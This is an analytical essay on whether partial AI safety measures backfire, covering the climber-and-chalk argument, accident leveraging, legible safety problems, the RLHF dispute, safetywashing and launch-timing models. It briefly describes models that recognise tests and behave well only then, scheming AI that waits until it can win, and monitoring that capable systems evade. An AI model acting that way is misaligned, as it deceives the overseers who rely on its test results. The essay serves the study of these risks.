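A second reply, mitigation, accepts that AI will fail but denies Getting Worse. The onlooker could hang a net below the climber or put cushions on the ground. Similarly, people could prepare to contain the damage from an AI failure, so that a more powerful system would not necessarily do more harm.

Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary precautions. If an AI is about to infect someone with a dangerous virus, they agree that doctors should develop an antiviral drug. But they doubt that mitigation can keep up with much more powerful systems, because it depends on the same fallible people and devices as prevention. It may also require even more precision. Anyone can make ripples in a pond by throwing in a rock, but cancelling them is extremely difficult. Some harms, such as death, cannot be reversed at all.

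According to this argument, mitigation could also make matters worse by changing when failures happen. It might postpone them until AI is more powerful, or spread them over a wider range of dates even if the average date stayed the same. Suppose the harm from a failure equals the square of the number of years that AI has been developing. A failure in year five then does 25 units of harm. If the failure is instead equally likely to happen in year two or year eight, the average date is still year five, but the average harm rises to 34.

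The late failure raises the average so much because harm grows at an increasing rate. If harm cannot exceed 25 units, perhaps because everyone is dead by then, the same spread lowers the average to 14.5. This part of the case against mitigation therefore holds only if harm keeps growing over the whole range of possible dates.

Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because they would help the climber get higher but she could also grab them to slow her fall. Stronger public defences seem to be like handles, because early detection of outbreaks raises the threshold and also saves lives in any outbreak that an AI eventually helps to cause. Monitoring is more like chalk if it only stops failures that present systems would otherwise cause, because it offers no protection once a system can evade it.

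### What happens after the first failure

Holists, who give the remaining reply, consider everything that follows the first failure as well as the failure itself. Cappelen and colleagues classify holism as a denial of the Comparison premise. But by their own description, holists agree that a safety measure makes the first failure worse. Holists dispute whether a worse first failure means a worse world, so they, like the mitigator, are denying Getting Worse.

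In one example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and a rescuer can save only the village. If she does, the first attack will hit the town and kill fifteen times as many people. She should still save the village, because total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. Likewise, if a final AI catastrophe is inevitable, people should still prevent the smaller disasters before it.

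Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can be certain of a final catastrophe, since a superhuman AI might pay as little attention to people as people pay to ants. This does not contradict their first premise, which concerns an event that kills at least 10,000. If the later attacks are uncertain, the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself, so saving the village could lead to more deaths than it prevents. They agree that this complicates the calculation. They also suggest that preventing small disasters could bring the final one closer, since AI that seems safe will attract more funding.

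Other holists appeal to learning. In Cappelen and colleagues' example, a climber without chalk has a minor fall and learns little from it. With chalk, she falls further, breaks an ankle and becomes more careful. On this view, the chalk helps by making her first failure serious enough to change her behaviour. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk is a bad idea for one climb, it is a bad idea for every later climb, and the harm adds up. They also doubt that organisations could learn fast enough to keep up with AI.

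Cappelen and colleagues' first answer assumes that what happens on one climb doesn't affect the next, which someone who appeals to learning denies. In a footnote, they discuss a bolder version of that appeal, in which a serious first failure would end all climbing forever and a mild one would not. They call this version somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it.

A last group of holists thinks the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a dangerous gamble, because each possible benefit has a corresponding harm. For example, an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

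A deeper problem with the comparison to a climber is that a fall ends her climb, but a disaster that killed 10,000 people might not end AI development. Developers might correct the fault and continue, and the larger failure would then happen as well. A small early failure is better than a large later one only if it happens instead of the larger one, so much depends on how likely the early failure is to prevent the later one.

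### An early failure against a later one

A small model can illustrate this. Suppose a safety measure would prevent an early failure that costs H1, while a later failure would cost H2. Without the measure, the early failure happens and, with chance r, leads people to prevent the later one. With the measure, the early failure does not happen and, with chance q, people use the extra time to solve the problem. The expected costs are:

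without the measure: H1 + (1 − r) × H2

with the measure: (1 − q) × H2

The measure is worthwhile when the second cost is lower than the first, which happens when q is greater than r − H1/H2.

In the first case, the early failure kills 10,000 people, the minimum that Cappelen and colleagues count as a failure, and the later one kills eight billion, roughly everyone alive. The ratio of early to later deaths, H1/H2, is then one in 800,000, so the measure is worthwhile only if q is at least about as large as r. The table assumes a 10 per cent chance that the extra time solves the problem.

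| Chance that the early failure prevents the later one (r) | Expected deaths without the measure | Expected deaths with the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 7.2 billion |
| 20% | 6.4 billion | 7.2 billion |
| 5% | 7.6 billion | 7.2 billion |

The top row corresponds to the climber, whose first fall always ends the climb. When r is 100 per cent, q must exceed 99.9998 per cent for the measure to be worthwhile, which explains why Cappelen and colleagues expect near perfection from the optimist. If r is 20 per cent, a one in five chance of solving the problem is enough. In the terrorist example, r is zero, and saving the village is right even if the rescuer has no hope of stopping the other attacks.

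In the second case the early failure already causes extinction, so H1 equals H2. The measure is worthwhile if q is greater than r − 1, which is never above zero, so any chance of solving the problem is enough. The formula counts the same deaths twice in this case, because people who die in the early failure cannot die again in the later one. The corrected condition is that q must be greater than zero. Even if q is zero, the measure gives people some extra years of life.

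In practice, nobody may know which case they are in. Let p be the chance that the early failure would kill everyone, and ignore the harm from a small failure. The measure is then worthwhile when q is greater than (1 − p) × r, because a warning is useful only if somebody survives to act on it. If r is 20 per cent for a failure that people survive, and p is 50 per cent, q has to exceed only 10 per cent.

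The size of a failure also affects how people respond to it, so delaying failure could reduce expected deaths at one stage and increase them at another. Suppose a disaster that kills 10,000 people has a 5 per cent chance of leading the survivors to prevent extinction, which would kill eight billion, while a disaster that kills ten million has a 50 per cent chance. If a safety measure delays the first failure until it kills ten million people instead of 10,000, expected deaths fall from 7.6 billion to about 4 billion. If a further measure delays the first failure until it kills everyone, expected deaths rise to eight billion.

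These invented numbers cannot settle whether a real measure is worthwhile, because nobody has measured q or r. But they do show that a critic of intermediate measures must establish both that the eventual failure will be worse and that an early failure is more likely to save people than the time gained by preventing it. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible will set q close to zero, but then r has to come almost entirely from the chance of a lasting halt, since an early failure would not make alignment any easier.

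### Fatal heights and pauses

Cappelen and colleagues recognise in a footnote that once a climber has reached a fatal height, climbing further cannot make her fall any worse. If harm has a maximum, they say, the argument applies only up to the height that might be fatal. They are not sure that harm from AI has a maximum, because an AI could do worse than kill everyone, such as enslaving people and torturing them forever.

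If extinction is the worst outcome that matters, the argument applies only while AI can kill 10,000 people but cannot yet kill everyone. That range of capability might be short. If it were 15 points wide on the Epoch Capabilities Index, AI would cross it in about a year at the present pace. The argument stops applying once AI *might* be able to kill everyone, so it ends earlier for someone who is unsure what the next systems will be able to do. Outcomes worse than extinction could extend the range, but only if a more powerful AI would be more likely to cause them, not just able to.

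The argument also gives little reason to oppose pauses. A climber who rests on a ledge gets no higher, and slower development likewise leaves the catastrophe threshold unchanged, so the first failure happens at the same level of power. The Comparison premise is therefore false for capability restraint, unless an overhang causes a sudden jump when development resumes. Yudkowsky and Soares have no reason to change their minds because of this argument, since they want a long halt rather than measures that postpone failure while development continues.

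Cappelen and colleagues might not mind this. They say that people who take their conclusion seriously might ban certain kinds of AI research or restrict hardware, as well as moving effort away from some kinds of safety work. But a pause does not answer their argument if developers use it only to produce more intermediate measures, because when development resumes, those measures will let AI grow more powerful before it fails.

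By the same reasoning, a developer could use an intermediate measure safely. Chalk is dangerous to the climber because she uses it to climb higher. If she used it only to improve her grip while she waited for help, it would reduce the chance of a fall without making the fall worse. Similarly, a developer could add better monitoring to its present system and wait before building a more powerful one. The Comparison premise is a prediction about how developers will respond to a safety measure, and it could be false if they show restraint.

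### Whether an accident would bring a halt

The value of r depends largely on whether a warning incident would persuade people to stop. Cappelen and Hawthorne take up this question in *AI Survival Stories*, a related paper written with the philosopher Simon Goldstein. They examine four ways humanity might survive AI. One is a worldwide ban on research into more powerful systems, which they call a "cultural plateau".

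Some proponents of this argument think an accident is one of the more plausible routes to a ban. Governments do not yet agree that AI threatens humanity, and each has a strong reason to keep developing it while others do. A shocking accident could convince them of the danger and help rivals coordinate by giving them all the same obvious thing to ban.

To show what prevention might cost, they imagine an AI system that could destroy a small city in 2030. A safety technology stops it, so the city survives and nobody intervenes in AI development. By 2040 companies have built a system that can get past the technology, and it destroys humanity. If the technology had not existed, the loss of the city might have led to a ban. (Foresters face a similar choice when they put out small fires that would have cleared away fuel.)

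However, the accident would have to be large enough to alarm people but small enough to survive, and larger accidents are less likely. AI must clearly have caused it, and it must be hard to blame on human error or on a fault that developers can easily fix. Governments would then have to agree on a ban and keep it in force. If a survivable accident had an even chance of passing each of four tests (a clear cause, no easy fix, an agreement and a lasting ban), r would be only about 6 per cent.

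Past accidents offer some support for both sides. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and that accidents at Chornobyl, Fukushima and Three Mile Island made nuclear reactors harder to build. But air pollution kills roughly seven million people a year and car crashes kill more than a million, and governments have not banned the machines responsible. None of the accidents that did hold back a technology has done so for a thousand years, the kind of period Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have in mind. A much shorter ban could still be useful to someone who hopes to solve alignment in the meantime.

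They do not conclude that people should let every accident happen, since preventing a particular accident may hardly change the chance of a ban and avoids the harm it would have done. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means using the accidents that do happen to build support for a ban. Campaigners would blame the AI industry as a whole rather than a few bad companies. Campaigners might also have reason to prefer laws that hold companies liable after an accident over laws that require a licence before release, because liability is less likely to prevent accidents.

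Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, find serious ethical and practical problems with this approach. People who profit from AI could dismiss a small accident as a technical fault, and after a near-extinction it might be too late for anyone to regain control. Sterri and Skjelbred add that there might be no warning at all, because a dangerous AI could behave well until it was powerful enough to win.

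If a scheming AI would never cause a small disaster, that weakens the plan to use accidents as warnings, but it also weakens the case against preventing them, because preventing accidents wouldn't remove a useful warning about scheming. The extra time may then be worth having even if q is small, provided that people use it to look for scheming rather than take good behaviour as proof of safety.

Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, discusses risks that build up gradually as AI spreads through connected parts of society and that might also give no early warning. She compares them to banks slowly reducing their cash reserves before a financial crisis. As long as a bank that ran short could borrow from another, there were no failures to prompt stricter regulation. When reserves fell far enough, the whole system became vulnerable to a shock.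 She recommends monitoring and testing the system's resilience, since by the time an accident happened, the damage would be widespread.

Vredenburgh also describes a regulator who does not require significant safety measures because they think only an accident will win support for a ban. This regulator intends the accident for its political effect, and so seems to be using the victims as a mere means of helping others. A regulator who chose loose rules to promote economic growth might avoid this objection, but then only luck would produce an accident severe enough to cause a ban and mild enough for humanity to survive.

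Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they never proposed causing accidents, since leveraging starts after one has happened. They also deny that leveraging means allowing accidents in the morally important sense, even if it makes them more likely, because nobody does everything possible to prevent accidents. This answers the objection for campaigners who respond to a disaster that nobody wanted, but not for legislators who choose liability over licensing partly because liability prevents fewer accidents. That choice is uncomfortably close to Vredenburgh's example.

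There is also a practical reason to try to prevent accidents. Sterri and Skjelbred note that people who have done nothing to stop an accident will find it hard to use it as a convincing argument for safety. If AI safety researchers waited for a disaster, they might have less influence afterwards, and r would fall. Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use public anger about jobs lost to AI to build support for a ban, since companies could not dismiss job losses as a fault as easily as they could an accident. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that labour unrest has usually delayed automation rather than stopped it, and that discontented workers in one country have little influence on another. An accident whose victims all lived in one country might also have little influence elsewhere.

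*AI Survival Stories* suggests that people could learn the lesson without an actual disaster, from a near-accident in which they narrowly stopped an AI from doing something terrible. A monitoring system that caught an AI in the act and preserved the evidence could then provide a warning without the deaths. Reactions to real incidents, including those at AI companies in 2026, give some indication of whether people would act on it. In the imagined story of the city, the safety technology stops the attack in 2030, but people do not act on the warning and development continues as before.

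## How partial safety can speed up development or hide danger

In Cappelen and colleagues' example, chalk keeps a climber on the rock for longer. A safety measure for AI might not delay disaster at all. It could remove a company's reason for waiting, or make AI more useful and so attract investment that speeds up development. It could also make developers think their systems are safer than they are.

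### How much extra speed cancels a measure

Suppose the best AI system is 30 points below the catastrophe threshold on the Epoch Capabilities Index and capability grows by 15 points a year, so two years remain. A measure that raises the threshold by 5 points extends this to 28 months if growth stays the same. If the measure also speeds up growth, some or all of the extra four months disappear. (The growth rate is roughly the current one, but the other numbers are invented.)

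| Growth after the measure | Calculation | Time left | Effect of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 35 ÷ 15 | 28 months | 4 months gained |
| 16.5 (10 per cent faster) | 35 ÷ 16.5 | 25.5 months | 1.5 months gained |
| 17.5 (17 per cent faster) | 35 ÷ 17.5 | 24 months | None |
| 18.75 (25 per cent faster) | 35 ÷ 18.75 | 22.4 months | 1.6 months lost |

A safety measure shortens the time to the threshold if it raises the growth rate by a larger percentage than it raises the distance left to cover. Here the measure adds 5 points to a distance of 30, so it breaks even if growth speeds up by about 17 per cent. If the distance were 60 points, the break-even increase would be about 8 per cent, because the faster growth would continue for longer.

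A temporary burst does less damage than a permanent increase. If growth rose by 20 per cent for one year and then fell back to 15 points, the measure would still gain about a month and a half, whereas it would lose about three weeks if the increase were permanent.

### Problems that leaders can see

A safety measure can speed up the release of dangerous AI even if it works and doesn't make the AI more capable. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and government officials can see or understand it, and so are unlikely to release an AI, or allow its release, while the problem looks unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well release an AI without solving them. Solving the legible problems removes the leaders' reason to wait, which leaves less time to solve the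 illegible ones. Dai therefore thinks that work on highly legible problems has little value and may do harm, much as capability research does.

According to Dai, the problems that are legible at most AI companies include models that express a wish for human extinction or help users build biological weapons. He finds illegible problems harder to illustrate, since most readers would not recognise his examples as problems. His list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, includes the need for AI systems to be philosophically competent if people are to rely on them for safety research, and people's tendency to neglect risks while they are trying to do good.

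Suppose a company will be able to build a dangerous system in two years, and researchers need four years to solve the legible problems and six to solve the illegible ones. If the company's leaders wait only until the legible problems are solved, they release the system in year four, two years too early. If more researchers work on the legible problems and solve them in three years, the leaders release the system three years too early. But if someone makes the illegible problems legible, the leaders wait until year six. This is why Dai considers making a problem legible almost as good as solving it.

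The example depends on leaders waiting. One commenter called this "the halt assumption" and doubted it. About a week after the "MechaHitler" incident, in which xAI's chatbot Grok posted praise of Hitler, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique of Anthropic's 2026 safety policy, gives another reason for doubt. It interprets the policy as withdrawing a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models, on the grounds that one developer's pause could make the world less safe if the others carried on.

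If the company in the example releases its system in year two whatever happens, work on legible problems cannot bring the release forward, and any progress by then makes the system less dangerous. Dai replied that his argument still applies to any problem that would hold up a release. With that restriction the argument remains valid, but it covers much less safety work. Anyone who uses it to discourage a project has to show that leaders would have delayed the release until the project was done.

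A dispute about one person's job shows how hard that can be. Dai wrote his post after feeling uneasy that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models and the document that describes how they should behave. A commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down over a mediocre version of that document. The commenter argued that without Carlsmith, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon and the document would be worse. This seems right for most work of this kind, but Dai's argument is stronger for the few problems that would embarrass a company at release.

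Others questioned whether researchers can go straight to the illegible problems. Dai himself credits Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, with the argument that some illegible problems can't be solved until legible ones are. For example, researchers may have to align present models before they can learn how to align much stronger ones. Dai asks in response whether there are less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. Another commenter pointed out that problems become easier to study as they become legible, because researchers can then reproduce them in experiments.

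People also disagree about what leaders will notice without help. One commenter cited a 2023 talk in which the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asks how present research could improve the alignment plan of a company about to release a transformative AI. On the commenter's reading, many technical problems are illegible to companies today but will become obvious before such a release, so it makes sense to have solutions ready. Dai is more pessimistic, especially about philosophical problems. If he is right, leaders will release AI without ever noticing some of the most important problems.

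Dai's argument is also a problem for people who want a halt. He thinks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, focuses too much on takeover by misaligned AI. If someone announced a breakthrough in alignment, the public might see no further reason for a halt, even though other dangers remained.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth agreed with much of the post but distrusted its central step, as he is suspicious of any argument that people should avoid an improvement because others will respond to it badly. Dai answered that capability research also causes harm through other people's decisions, since someone has to release the system too early or fail to secure it. Wentworth was more worried that solutions to legible problems make the illegible ones worse. His main example was the training method that turned language models into usable assistants.

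### The dispute over learning from human feedback

That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, defends it as a necessary first step. When he began, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate one another to help a human judge, use much of the same machinery. He also thought researchers would learn more about RLHF's eventual failures by building it than by speculating.

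Critics said that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. Christiano replied that RLHF had little effect on companies' income at the time, since training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway once it became important. In a footnote added later, he made a wild guess that his work at OpenAI had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

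Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this hard to believe so soon after the success of ChatGPT. In the comments he estimated that ChatGPT would have the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to converse directly with users and had let many more people try it. People had not noticed how good language models had become, and he thought they would probably have found out by the time GPT-4 came out.

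Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about how much investment ChatGPT attracted than about how much it sped up AI development. Habryka guessed that total investment was $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano estimated that without its release, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly into building powerful AI and would bring more companies into the race.

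In the example above, a five-point rise in the threshold was worth four months, or about 17 weeks. An acceleration as large as ChatGPT's would cancel at most a quarter of that gain by Christiano's estimate, and between half and nine-tenths by Habryka's. These estimates aren't enough to tell whether RLHF was worthwhile, because nobody knows how far it raised the threshold. RLHF may even have lowered the threshold, if training on human approval teaches models to mislead the people who rate them.

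The available comparisons between models do not show how much RLHF added to their usefulness. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 without it, at least in the narrow sense of the term, and text-davinci-003 with it. Christiano had seen evidence of real but modest differences between the two, though OpenAI may have changed other things as well. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which an outsider guessed had not had RLHF, and called it "economically unviable". Another commenter blamed Sydney's problems on poor training, since it repeated itself far more than other models without RLHF.

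*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI alignment company Conjecture, attacks Christiano's reasoning more generally. Conjecture argues that the market for ideas in machine learning is inefficient, so nobody should assume that others will soon make the same discovery. If every alignment researcher assumed this, their small accelerations would add up. Conjecture also argues that a small early gain can bring catastrophe significantly closer because AI progress is exponential.

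The claim about exponential growth needs an extra assumption. If capability doubles every year, a one-off gain of 5 per cent brings every later level forward by about 26 days, whether the gain comes now or in five years. This lead time stays the same even as the capability gap between the two paths widens. An early gain brings danger forward by more than this only if it also raises the rate of growth, for example by drawing in investors and new competitors. Habryka thought ChatGPT had done roughly this.

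Christiano's point that others would have developed RLHF anyway reduces the credit it deserves for safety as well as the blame for speeding up development. Suppose a measure raises the threshold by five points and speeds growth from 15 to 18 points a year, and somebody else would have introduced it one year later. The threshold ends up in the same place either way, but early introduction leaves capability three points higher, which brings the danger two months closer. Introducing the measure early is then worthwhile only if what researchers do with it in the meantime makes up for those two months. Christiano does claim this benefit, since he wanted RLHF early to start on the next problem.

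He also argued that holding RLHF back would create an overhang, with people underestimating AI for longer and then catching up abruptly. Conjecture replied that using up an overhang is the same activity as discovering new capabilities, and gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which users ask a model to write out its reasoning. A small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew about this technique for a few years before it became widely known and companies started training models to use it. Conjecture thought that obscurity slowed progress considerably.

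Conjecture expects people to find plausible excuses for capability research because companies and investors reward it so heavily. It therefore wants overwhelming evidence before anyone does such research in the name of safety. Christiano, who defends some of this work, rejects the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and says each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure.

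Commenters on Dai's post had the same disagreement in 2025. One said that fear of advancing capabilities had kept researchers away from concrete ideas, and that the lost progress on obscure safety problems outweighed the time gained. Another thought that new capabilities had done more harm than missed opportunities, but admitted that this would be difficult to study without bias.

### Passing tests and looking safe

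False confidence leaves the threshold and the rate of growth alone, but changes where developers stop. Suppose a measure raises the threshold from 30 points away to 35. The model has learned to recognise the developer's tests and behaves well during them, so the developer believes the threshold is 45 points away. It plans to stop after three years and passes the real threshold after 28 months, eight months before the planned stop. Without the measure, a developer who knew where the threshold was would have stopped in time. (Drivers could make a similar mistake by going faster in a car they believe to be safer.)

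Honest tests can also mislead if they measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether better scores on safety benchmarks simply reflect more capable models. They calculated a general capability score for each of 26 language models trained for conversation or instructions, using 12 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and logic. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean the rankings were identical, and a negative one that more capable models tended to be less safe.

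| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −67% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance tests, have a correlation of about 82 per cent. A company could therefore train a larger model, score higher on the first three benchmarks and announce an advance in safety without doing any safety work. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. They complain that Google DeepMind reported one part of a bias test as a safety result, although the test's designers had included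 that part only to check ordinary question answering.

An improvement can still be useful when the correlation is high, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in at least one respect. But such an improvement gives little reason to think that safety is keeping up with capability. A low correlation, meanwhile, does not show that a benchmark measures anything important. The study covers models that companies have long since replaced, and does not report whether anyone relaxed other precautions because of a good score.

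Christiano considered the objection that RLHF gives people a "false sense of security" by hiding symptoms of deeper problems. He answered that developers without RLHF would cover up the symptoms in some other way, and that superficial problems lead people to look for deep solutions less often than the objection implies. Researchers can also still train models without RLHF when they want to see the symptoms. These replies are good if the company would have released the model anyway, but less convincing if ugly behaviour in public would have made it wait. Whether it would have waited is again a question about the halt assumption.

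A long run of real successes could produce the same mistake. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* argues that many safeguards that work when each generation of AI is slightly stronger than the last will fail once AI rapidly improves itself. Its author has the impression that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects the company to notice this moment coming and slow down. If the argument is correct, a developer would be most confident just when its past results had stopped being a good guide.

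### What would show that a measure backfired

The best evidence of a safety measure's effect on capability would come from training the same model with and without the measure, then comparing how well each version performs and sells. The two OpenAI models came closest to this, but outsiders could not tell what else had changed. Such a comparison would also miss any effect on rivals and investors, which is mostly what Christiano and Habryka disagree about. To estimate that effect, researchers would need to know how companies changed their spending plans after a release and what they would have spent otherwise.

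If Dai's mechanism is at work, companies' minutes or messages might show that leaders held a model back over one problem, knew of no other reason to wait, and released it once engineers had fixed that problem. His post relies on reasoning about incentives rather than on such records, and the Pentagon contract is a single anecdote against his view. To find evidence of false confidence, researchers would have to compare what developers believed with what a harder test later revealed, and check whether the developers had dropped other protections in the meantime.

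Current measurements of overall progress are too coarse to help. In the worked example, an increase from 15 to 17.5 points a year cancels the safety measure's entire benefit, but could go unnoticed because both rates lie within Epoch AI's range of 13 to 18.

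## How long a delay is worth: models of risk over time

Even if a safety measure delays AI without side effects, people could still wait too long. Every year of delay adds background risk, while the safety gained each year tends to shrink as researchers use up the easier discoveries. At some point, another year of delay does more harm than good. A few simple models estimate when that happens, with results ranging from launching superhuman AI at once to waiting for centuries. Most of this range comes from different assumptions about how fast research makes AI safer and how much harm a year of waiting does.

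### When to stop waiting

Suppose people could launch superhuman AI whenever they chose. A launch today would cause a catastrophe with probability P, the transition risk. Research lowers P at a yearly rate s, measured as a proportion of its current value (for example, 20 per cent). Each year of waiting carries a probability m of some other catastrophe, the background risk. People succeed if they survive both the wait and the launch.

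A further year of waiting lowers the transition risk by about s × P. It also exposes people to the background risk m, but this only matters in the cases where the launch would have gone well, which have a probability of 1 − P. Waiting therefore pays while

s × P > m × (1 − P)

As P falls, the gain on the left shrinks and the cost on the right grows. People should stop waiting when the two are equal, which happens at

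P = m ÷ (m + s)

The same rule follows from the chance of success after a delay of t years, which is e^(−mt) × (1 − P). The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait and the second is the chance of surviving the launch. The product is largest when its rate of change is zero, and this gives the stopping level above. The best delay is the time P needs to fall to that level from its starting value P₀:

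best delay = ln(P₀ × (m + s) ÷ m) ÷ s

If P₀ is already below the stopping level, people should launch at once. The table shows the formula's results for a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls at 20 per cent a year.

| Background risk (m) | Transition risk at which waiting stops | Best delay | Chance of success (80% if people launch at once) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 0.5% | 18 years | 98% |
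| 0.75% a year | 3.6% | 9 years | 90% |
| 2.5% a year | 11% | 3 years | 83% |

The stopping level is above zero whenever there is background risk. Someone who follows the rule will eventually launch a system that could still cause a catastrophe, because waiting to remove the last fraction of a per cent of risk is more dangerous than accepting it.

Binder published a model of this kind in 2021. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises its result as follows: the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. "Safety" has to mean the chance that a launch succeeds, 1 − P, which grows at a proportional rate of s × P ÷ (1 − P). Setting this rate equal to m gives the rule above. Someone who compared s directly with m would wrongly conclude that people should wait forever, since s, at 20 per cent, is always more than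 m, at 0.1 per cent.

Binder's model also implies that a government afraid of its own destruction would launch too early for everyone else. Suppose the government's yearly risk of being destroyed is 2.5 per cent, while humanity's is 0.1 per cent. The government would then do best to launch once the transition risk falls below 11 per cent, but the threshold for humanity is 0.5 per cent. If a new safety technique lowers the transition risk from 15 to 10 per cent, the government launches, even though humanity would be better off if it kept reducing the risk.

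### Whose deaths count as background risk

The three values of m in the table measure different things. The lowest, 0.1 per cent, is an invented figure for the yearly chance of a disaster that ends civilisation. The middle one is roughly the share of the world's population that dies each year. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, which comes to about 62 million a year among some 8.2 billion people. The highest is Bostrom's own. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, which corresponds to a constant risk of one in 40 a year.

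Someone who cares only whether humanity survives would use the first value, because humanity outlives its individual members, while someone who cares about the people alive today would use one of the others. If a safe superhuman AI could cure ageing and disease, delaying it would harm anyone who died during the delay, because they would miss the cure by a few years.

This cost is large. If AI really could have saved everyone who dies in a given year, a year's delay loses 62 million lives. A single percentage point of extinction risk also represents 82 million lives on average, however. Counting only people now alive, a further year of waiting therefore saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the transition risk by about three-quarters of a percentage point. With m at 0.1 per cent, a cut of a tenth of a point would be enough. (Both figures are slightly too high, because an AI launch that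 fails would not have saved anybody.)

The choice of m also changes the value of a modest safety measure, such as the better monitoring in the earlier example, which gave four months of delay. If the transition risk is 20 per cent and safety research reduces it at a rate of 20 per cent a year, waiting four months raises the chance of success by about 1.3 percentage points when m is 0.1 per cent, but by only about 0.6 points when m is 2.5 per cent.

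Choosing the wrong delay can substantially lower the chance of success. With m at 0.1 per cent, waiting only three years gives an 89 per cent chance instead of 98. With m at 2.5 per cent, waiting 18 years gives a 63 per cent chance, compared with 80 per cent for launching immediately. Small errors have little effect, though. In the second case, waiting six years instead of three lowers the chance only from 83 to 81 per cent.

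### Bostrom's calculation for people now living

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom took the impersonal perspective, in which future people also count. His 2026 paper takes what he calls the person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of existing people. He leaves the impersonal analysis to future work, which he says may never get done.

Bostrom compares AI development to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. The patient may die during surgery, but will also die without it. A better surgeon might become available if the patient waits, but each month of waiting brings some risk of a fatal heart attack.

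He begins with a choice between launching superhuman AI immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

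(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. At that limit, nearly every such gamble ends in extinction, but the rare successes offset the losses because they give people lives 35 times as long as an ordinary one.

This result depends heavily on the estimated lifespan of 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. Bostrom considers the 1,400-year estimate conservative because superhuman AI might also prevent accidents and infectious diseases, which cause some of the remaining deaths.

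A footnote explains that x can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the other 4 per cent another 1,400 years would then count as an improvement, since average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 56. Few people would accept this even if they accepted the gamble. The formula treats the two alike because it depends only on the average.

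Bostrom then lets people choose when to launch. His model differs from the basic rule by counting the years that people live before the launch, including in cases where it fails. As a result, waiting costs slightly less, and the stopping level becomes

P = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + s)

where m₀ is the yearly risk of death before the launch and m₁ is the risk after a successful one. The table gives the best delays for some of his starting risks. Its first column lists the percentage by which the transition risk falls over a full year.

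| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

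Very slow and very fast progress in reducing risk both favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the first year of waiting removes half a percentage point of risk, but deaths during that year amount to a loss of more than one point, so waiting is not worthwhile. If the risk falls by 90 per cent a year, waiting is extremely valuable at first, but in less than two years the risk is down to about 1 per cent and there is little left to gain. The longest delay, almost ten years, comes when the risk falls by 7 or 8 per cent a year, which is fast enough to justify waiting but slow enough that waiting remains worthwhile for years.

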